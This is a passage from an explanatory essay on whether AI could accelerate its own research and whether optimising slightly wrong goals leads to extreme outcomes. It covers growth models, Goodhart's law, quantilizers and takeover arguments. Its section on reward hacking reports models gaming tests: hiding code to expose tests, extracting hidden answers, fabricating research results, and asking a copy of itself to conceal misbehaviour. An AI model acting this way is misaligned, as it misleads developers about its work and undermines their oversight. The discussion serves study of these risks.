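*λ* exceeds *β* exactly when the ratio *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. Researchers call this ratio *r*, the return to research effort. If research effort keeps doubling while the pace of progress stays steady, technology doubles *r* times for every doubling of effort.

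In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, assuming that AI had fully automated AI research. They held the supply of chips constant, which is reasonable over a short period because companies can use better software almost immediately, while chip factories and data centres take years to build. This also makes the test stricter, because extra chips would add to the acceleration.

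The estimates of *r* cluster around the dividing line. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

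The data do not rule out an *r* of 0.45 or an *r* of 2.52, which would lead to very different futures. The historical estimates might also be too high for a period when only software improves. Researchers made the gains behind these estimates while their supply of chips was growing severalfold each year, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on having more chips.

### What remains for people to do

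The basic equation treats all research effort as interchangeable, so enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli points out that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A plan to replace talented researchers with a million copies of a mediocre AI system relies on the same flawed assumption.

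A more realistic model divides research into tasks, some that AI can do and some that it can't. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used such a model in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on invention, they found that runaway growth was possible in principle but that whatever is hardest to improve would hold it back. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a similar conclusion in 2026, arguing that human labour improves slowly, so an economy that still needs it can't have runaway growth.

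The tasks that people still do could limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, and total output is the harmonic mean of the output on each one, a kind of average that low values pull down. If AI makes output on half the tasks infinite while people do the other half as before, total output only doubles. If AI does the same for 90% of the tasks, total output rises tenfold.

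People would probably not carry on as before, though. Those whose old tasks AI had taken over could help with the tasks that were left. If everyone moved in this way, automating half the tasks would raise output fourfold, and automating 90% would raise it a hundredfold. The gain is larger still if plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli's calibration assumes somewhat more scope for this than the harmonic mean does:

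| Share of tasks that AI does | Harmonic mean, people stay put | Harmonic mean, people move | Tadepalli's calibration, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume unlimited computing power for the automated tasks. They are all finite, as the bottleneck argument implies, but they are low only while people still do a large part of the work. Narayanan's 1.5-fold limit for software engineers applies when AI has taken over a third of the job, and we can infer little from it about what happens at 99%.

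Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues used this gap in the argument in 2026. They found that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if the share of tasks that AI can do rose fast enough, even if AI never became able to do them all. On Tadepalli's calibration, each halving of the work that only people can do raises the ceiling almost sixfold, and that work can keep halving indefinitely.

### Two conditions for an explosion

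Tadepalli combines the growth equation with the task model and derives two conditions that must both hold. The first concerns efficiency, meaning how much research an AI system does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already perform. The second concerns capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can perform.

Let *η* be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, and *μ* the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. Let *σ* measure how easily one task substitutes for another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the highest value the model allows for). An explosion requires that

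*λη*/*β* > 1 and *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1.

Each expression is a rate of return. If it is above 1, each doubling of research effort produces more than enough progress to double the effort again. The smaller of the two returns determines the outcome in the long run, however large the other is. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the work left to people limits progress. If it learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

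Tadepalli uses the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate a return on capability of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 already mentioned. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion follows in 49% of draws, and efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of them.

The 49% mostly reflects ignorance, like the even odds given by the forecaster who couldn't decide between two theories of growth. Tadepalli calculates that learning how fast efficiency is improving would alone remove 45% of the uncertainty. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress lead to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

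The model also leaves out two of the most likely obstacles, which are shortages of the chips that automated researchers would need for experiments and for training the next AI model. It does cover the chips that run the researchers themselves. A shortage of chips for either experiments or training would put the chance of an explosion below 49%.

### Experiments, data and waiting

AI companies use most of their research computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. Even a million automated researchers would therefore be limited by the number of chips available for their experiments.

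How much this matters depends on how big the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, and they might get better at it with more research. But results from small experiments may not hold at a scale nobody has tried. The question is still open. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers and chips can substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive.

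New algorithms may also be of no use without more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training power, *T*, multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms, *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips.

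Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they kept getting more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. If chips became scarce, automated researchers could look for methods that work well with fewer. The historical data can't show whether such methods exist.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have worked around this by letting models try problems and learn from whether they succeed. The same approach suits AI research, because an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments on living things.

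AI research may have to wait for large training runs, which can take three months or more. If each generation of AI required a full run of that length, a company could produce at most four successive generations a year, however capable its researchers were. Companies can ease this limit by improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs.

Acceleration could also begin and then stop. If training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then reducing that process's computing needs to zero would double overall efficiency and leave AI with nothing more to contribute. The low-level code that runs on the chips has a similar limit. If it already runs at half its maximum possible speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations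 growth spurts and think they are likely.

These obstacles don't prove that an explosion is impossible, but they show why it wouldn't follow simply from AI doing the research. A serious shortage of chips, data or time would be enough to prevent one.

### From faster research to a faster economy

Explosive progress inside AI companies need not cause explosive growth in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI research can speed itself up even if only narrow capabilities accelerate. AI might then solve a series of long-standing problems in mathematics while work in hospitals and on building sites changed little. Narrow progress could also spread to the rest of the economy if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples and used the method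 to master other kinds of work.

Economists' forecasts of growth differ enormously, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks on which AI would be profitable within the decade, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The calculation is sound if AI does a few more tasks a little more cheaply, but it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention and covers only ten years.

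Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask what would happen if AI eventually did every task, and conclude that several commonly cited obstacles are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections, because a huge gain spread over a long enough period looks like ordinary growth. But automating the last tasks would also remove the last bottlenecks, so the growth might not be spread evenly.

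The harmonic mean can show how uneven growth might be. Suppose that AI automates another 1% of all tasks each year for a century and makes each one a hundred times as productive, while people stay at the tasks they already do. The economy grows by about 1% in the first year and 2% in the fiftieth, so an economist looking at the first 50 years of data would see no remarkable effect from AI. Growth passes 30% only in the last three years, and output doubles in the final year.

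Acemoglu therefore disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu about the facts less than the gap between their estimates would imply, because his could be right for its decade and theirs for a later one. They make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything, how soon it will do so, and whether it will speed up research on the way. Growiec and Prettner similarly think that models of gradual automation stop applying once AI does research or surpasses people at all cognitive work. Growth would then no longer be limited by people, and they expect it could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year, assuming that energy and other necessities keep up.

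Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends heavily on how well machines can replace people, which economists can model only crudely. *GATE* (2025), which models the whole economy under automation, represents this with a single constant. It describes this approach as "quite simplified" and says the real pattern is probably richer and changes over time. If AI moves from helping people to replacing them, a number fitted to the early years will give misleading results for later ones.

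A richer economy could in turn speed up AI, since companies could afford more chips and would collect more data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the software loop, and politics could interrupt it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. So far, there is little sign of the loop in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

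### What AI companies and outsiders have measured

The most striking figures come from AI companies' reports about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. Each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did better 64% of the time.

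The company also keeps an index of how much of its AI research its models carry out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's models made the ratings, so the index depends on how they judge their own work. It also doesn't measure how fast the research advances.

OpenAI has published a chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. This spending is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful. But spending is an input to research, and it can also rise because budgets are generous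 or because each result has become harder to get.

Estimates of productivity gains are smaller. In a company survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, half the increase in lines of code. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR study of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers turned out to be less productive with AI than without it.

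METR has also tested whether AI agents can advance research that people have already worked on hard. The test was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each further 1% gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500. METR gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 of computing each, but they made only small contributions.

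This result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples up to a certain height. The robot quickly strips the low branches of a new tree but finds little on a tree that people have already picked over. A rush of improvements after a company adopts coding agents could therefore be a one-off gain. It would turn into lasting acceleration only if each new agent could find improvements beyond the reach of the last one, and arrived soon enough. The contest shows how far six models could get on one task in 2026.

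### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to combine these pieces in a single test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in training computing power, or an equivalent gain in algorithms, has added about 15 points to a model's score. They assume that the return to research is 1, in which case progress sustains itself only if those 15 points also raise research effort tenfold, or by roughly 15% per point.

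Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, nobody had shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Reaching that threshold would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that the effect on research is smaller than the effect on people's productivity, because people's work is only one of the things research requires.

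The conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers, though. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of ten times. If we use that estimate and change nothing else, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain, worth about 4% a point, would not. Research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

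It is therefore too early to be confident that the loop is not sustaining itself, though the evidence suggests it probably isn't. Two of the economists involved, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain from each point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

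Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They estimate that once AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Chan's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who know more than outsiders about how these companies work but have an interest in how people see their products. The group acknowledges that current systems have weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

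### Readings that would show acceleration or a bottleneck

The most informative measurement would be the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If this began to fall much faster than before, while the company's staff and supply of chips grew no faster than usual, AI would be speeding up its own improvement. The comparison must account for staff and chips because both have been growing two- or threefold a year, and a company could also speed up progress by adding more of both. Outsiders can't currently make this calculation because companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

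A company could also measure the 15% threshold directly by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one and comparing how much each group achieves. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, a gain of more than 15% for each point on the index would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop if it were repeated over several generations of models. A single high reading would not be strong evidence, because a growth spurt would also produce one.

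If experiments took up a growing share of an AI company's research budget while the cost of AI labour fell, that would be a sign that its research was limited by chips rather than ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier check of asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff and the same chips, or with twice the chips and the same staff. If they would gain little from more staff, they would also gain little from a million automated researchers.

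Lines of code are a poor measure of acceleration on their own, because both sides expect them to rise. If research hit a bottleneck, there would be more code and more experiments, but the computing power needed for a given result would fall no faster than before. If the acceleration were narrow, algorithms would improve faster and faster, but the same models would get no quicker at learning unfamiliar work or judging which research questions were worth asking.

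## Whether powerful optimisation turns small errors into extreme results

If AI does speed up its own research, developers will have systems that pursue goals far more effectively than today's, but developers may give these systems slightly wrong goals. People who expect extreme outcomes think such a system would create a world in which nearly everything was wrong, while those who expect moderate outcomes think small errors usually have small effects.

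### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that small omissions from a mind's values can have large effects. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't mind repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has helped a friend when it hasn't helped anyone. A third makes genuine discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure that such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

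Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with mistaken values would not see them as mistaken, because it would have only those values to judge by. He also argues that a mind can succeed without getting bored. In his view, exploring is useful until an agent knows its options well, but after that most possible agents would keep repeating the best one they had found.

These examples show that some omissions could ruin the future if an AI pursued its goal without limit. They don't show that developers are likely to make those omissions. Yudkowsky says the full defence of his claim is spread over most of his earlier posts.

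The kind of error also matters. *On the fragility of values*, a post on LessWrong, argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Suppose an AI maximises *U* + *W*, where *U* covers everything people value and *W* is a pointless extra goal worth between 0 and 1. The AI would never give up more than 1 unit of *U* for *W*, which is a trivial loss if *U* can reach a million. An AI with a small extra goal could therefore be much safer than one that lacks a single important value.

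A reply to the post adds that a good left out of the goal may survive anyway. For example, nobody tries to maximise carbon dioxide, but the modern world produces a lot of it. What happens to the good depends on whether pursuing the goal happens to produce it or uses up what it needs.

### Goodhart's law and its extremal form

People who can't measure what they want have to use a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

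- In the regressional form, choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the scores. The student who comes top in an exam is probably able, but probably also had some luck.
- In the extremal form, a proxy that works in ordinary conditions stops working at extreme values.
- In the causal form, someone changes the proxy without changing what it stands for. A teacher who raises everyone's grades has not taught them anything.
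- In the adversarial form, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The extremal form is the most relevant to extreme outcomes. It often arises when someone fits a simple rule to ordinary cases, where the terms they leave out are too small to matter. For example, suppose that spending *x* minutes a day on a language-learning app is worth *x* − *x*²/100 to the user. Among people who spend up to five minutes, the value is almost the same as the number of minutes, so minutes look like an excellent proxy. A system that maximises minutes helps users until they reach 50 a day, when the value peaks at 25. At 100 minutes the value is back to zero, and at 200 it is −200. The same formula applies to light and heavy users, but the squared term is so small for light users that it is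 hard to detect in their data.

Sometimes the relationship between two quantities changes. Wind speed, for example, varies with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct for windmills could be wrong for balloons.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes regressional errors as the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can adjust their expectations. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, because a system may work well for a long time and then behave very differently once it becomes more powerful.

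### When omitted goods fall as far as they can

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when pursuing an incomplete goal must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a goal that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

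Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score better.

They then prove that the person's losses can be arbitrarily large if a missing attribute can fall far enough. The result requires that moving the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. This condition can hold when each attribute brings less and less benefit as it grows, or takes more and more resources to increase.

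Their example is a website that ranks posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, and the site's value is the sum of its scores on all four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the site starts out strong on the other two, and that no score can fall below zero:

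| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does a lot of good at first, and the site would be as valuable as possible if the system stopped partway. Instead, the site ends up about 12% worse than it started. The loss is small rather than catastrophic because no score can fall below zero. If well-being could sink to −1,000, and every drop freed a little more attention for advertising, the system would push it to −1,000. If the four scores were multiplied instead of added, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's multiplicative model, the final value would be zero.

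An incomplete goal therefore leads to an extreme loss only if pursuing it takes resources that the omitted goods also need. A system that ranks posts can take people's attention but not their food, whereas one that ran most of the economy could divert almost anything people need to other uses, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die. The system also has to keep optimising until it can do no better, without anyone changing its goal.

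One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to leave every attribute omitted from its goal exactly as it was. If the goal also weights the included attributes properly, any gain the robot makes towards that goal is a real gain. But its designers would have to protect a very large number of things without having a list of them.

The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the goal. In the example, they could start with revenue and engagement, because small improvements there use the least attention, and revise the goal once the scores were equal. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and doesn't resist new instructions. If it might waste resources, the person can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately. An intelligence explosion would make it harder for people to keep up.

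### Choosing the best of a thousand

A goal can also cover everything people care about but measure it imprecisely. The result of strong optimisation then depends on what the errors are like.

Suppose a system has to choose one of 1,000 plans, whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system has access only to a score for each plan, which equals the plan's true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

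The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The winning plan's true value therefore averages about 2.29, which is half its score but still far higher than the average for a plan picked at random.

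Now suppose that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not extremely rare. For example, let every error be at least 1, and let it exceed any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*². The largest error among 1,000 plans will then typically be more than 30, and the plan that has it will usually win whatever its true value. The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan:

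| Number of plans | Chosen by true value | Chosen by score, normal errors | Chosen by score, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | about 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | about 0.003 |

With normal errors, more optimisation keeps helping. With heavy-tailed ones, a choice between two plans does more good than a choice among a million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It studies a common way of training language models, in which a reward model trained on people's ratings scores the language model's answers. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour, hoping to stop the language model from finding strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

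If the errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. A model could behave normally except for very rare answers whose scores are far too high. If one answer in a million were scored a billion points too high, the average score would rise by 1,000. The model would hardly have changed, so the penalty would be tiny, but its answers would be no better.

Kwa and colleagues then used two fairly small open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or AI-written texts. Most of the scores looked close to normally distributed. A direct search for texts with unusually high scores also found none high enough to make the trick worthwhile. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future systems may learn from other kinds of reward.

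The reassuring result also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and in practice they probably aren't. If only plans of roughly average value have errors, the highest scores will go to average plans with large errors, and stricter selection will stop finding better plans. Kwa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the quality of answers eventually fell as models were optimised harder for a reward model's scores. They suspect that whatever inflated the scores also made the answers worse.

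*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The heavy-tailed column in the table is an example of the weak form, because the chosen plan is only as good as a random one.

Optimisation leads to disaster only if high scores go together with harm, as when a robot takes resources from everything its goal omits. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that research on Goodhart's law has not directly addressed which models could be used to assess whether the result would be as bad as extinction. An extreme result is mathematically possible, but we can't determine from the mathematics how likely it is.

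### Grace's objections

Katja Grace (2022), of the research project AI Impacts, challenges several steps of the argument for catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She points out that people's values also differ from one another, and might still differ after endless reflection. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than another person deciding the future. We therefore need to know how close an AI's values must be to ours, but nobody knows this. Her argument is less reassuring to someone who thinks most people's ideal futures would also be nearly worthless, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's linear views can imply.

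Grace also thinks Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person who writes down human values from memory might leave out boredom. But AI learns from examples, and when it learned to generate pictures of faces, almost none of the faces lacked a nose. If AI learns values as well as it has learned faces, it may make many small errors instead of one large omission.

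This is a good objection to the claim that AI will lack an important value, but it is less convincing about what happens when AI optimises for the values it has learned. A face generator produces typical faces, but a system that searched for the picture with the highest "face score" might find something that no longer looked like a face, because it would be searching where the score was least reliable. *Embedded Agency* makes the same distinction between typical outputs and those that come from optimising too hard.

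Grace replies that AI may not optimise very hard. No real system can maximise perfectly, because the calculations would take too long. Systems could range from a thermostat to one that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules, without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Customers might prefer such robots, particularly if robots that optimised harder tended to cause damage. Many systems could also have only short-term goals. A program whose only goal is to win a timed chess game has no reason to use that time to acquire money.

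Since she wrote, companies have begun to sell agents that work towards a goal for hours, so demand for goal-directed systems is strong. But these agents usually work on finite tasks that people set, which is still far from trying to control the world.

Her third objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people owe their power more to inherited knowledge and tools than to intelligence. Grace adds cooperation as another source of that power. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even though someone as brilliant as John von Neumann worked on it. A slightly superhuman AI would probably sell its work as people do, and its owners would keep the money. Power would then stay dispersed among many people and organisations.

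Grace's argument is strong against a takeover by one moderately superhuman system. It is weaker against the millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues think one company could eventually run, because these could share what they learn. Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. Her argument also doesn't rule out a slower transfer of power.

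### What it costs to optimise less

If the danger comes from optimising too hard, designers could build systems that optimise less. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. In our example, it might pick at random among all plans that score above 2. It will miss the best plans, but a low threshold exposes it to few extreme errors. Raising the threshold to get better results brings back the danger. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, the plans above a very high threshold are on average no better than the rest. A satisficer also has no reason to avoid a disastrous plan that scores above the threshold.

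A quantilizer chooses at random from a fixed top fraction of the options, such as the top 10%. This puts a limit on how much the system can increase any danger. If one plan in a million is a disaster, the worst possibility is that every disastrous plan is in the top tenth. The chance of picking one is then 1 in 100,000. With normal errors, the choice between safety and performance looks like this:

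| How the system chooses | Average true value | Most by which it can multiply a disaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 10 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 100 |
| The best of 1,000 | 2.29 | 1,000 |
| The best of 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 1,000,000 |

Choosing from the top 10% gives up almost half the benefit of choosing the best of 1,000. The guarantee also depends on the options the system starts with. If they resemble things people already do, disasters should be rare, but so should solutions that no person would have thought of. A system that takes a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster with each decision still has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 decisions. A company that uses a quantilizer may also lose business to one that accepts more risk.

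Designers could instead cap the reward, so that no error can earn an enormous score. The drawbacks depend on the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. If its reward were capped for both gains and losses, it would have no reason to stop a loss from growing once it had passed the cap.

### How current systems exploit their tests

Models rewarded for succeeding at a task, such as passing a set of software tests, may learn to get the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. A model that finds the answers to the tests has optimised the proxy (passing them), even though its developers wanted it to learn to program.

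METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR does this with more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. Sol sometimes hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

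| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of what Sol can do. It judged from other tests and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had also noticed the problem and, according to R&D World, acknowledged cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

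*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by giving a range of models the same tool-using tasks and counting how often they exploit a flaw. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GPT-4o completed fewer tasks, 79.5%, and had an exploit rate of 0.9%. On these tasks, at least, a model could be highly capable without cheating.

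Models tend to cheat more on harder tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changed coding tasks so that models could pass the tests only by cheating. Leading models cheated often, and stronger ones generally cheated more. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every way for the answers to leak and found that nearly all the models still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the whole file system for hidden tests. As models improve, they may therefore cheat less on familiar tasks but cheat again when people give them harder ones.

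These results are good evidence that AI systems pursue proxies, sometimes in ways their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence for extreme outcomes. Once a program has passed its tests, the model can't score any higher, so it gains nothing by taking more resources from anything else. The usual harm is a faulty program or a misleading test result. Gui considers the behaviour a shortcut that models learned during training because the answers were available there. It might become less common if developers fixed their training tasks.

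The case for extreme outcomes would be stronger if a system kept acquiring resources after finishing its task, or tried to stop its owners from correcting it. METR's evaluation contains a hint of the second behaviour. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would be more worried if a future model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

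## Whether people are biased towards expecting stability

People who expect extreme outcomes sometimes say that others reject their view because of a cognitive bias, a systematic error in judgement, rather than the evidence. Someone who underestimates growth and assumes the future will resemble the present would expect AI to have moderate effects whether or not that was true. Psychologists have good evidence for some of these biases, but they have also found others that make dramatic futures seem more likely than they are.

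### Underestimating exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary index of air pollution that went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so another five years of the same growth would take the index to about 22,000. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct figure, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

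*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) summarises these results with a simple model in which people use only part of the true exponent. Most people used about a fifth of it when they saw numbers and about a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. For the pollution index, using a fifth of the exponent means growth of 22% a year instead of 172%, so a typical guess would be roughly 400 instead of 22,000. A typical guess from a graph would be about 180.

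Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that giving people a longer series does not help them extrapolate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

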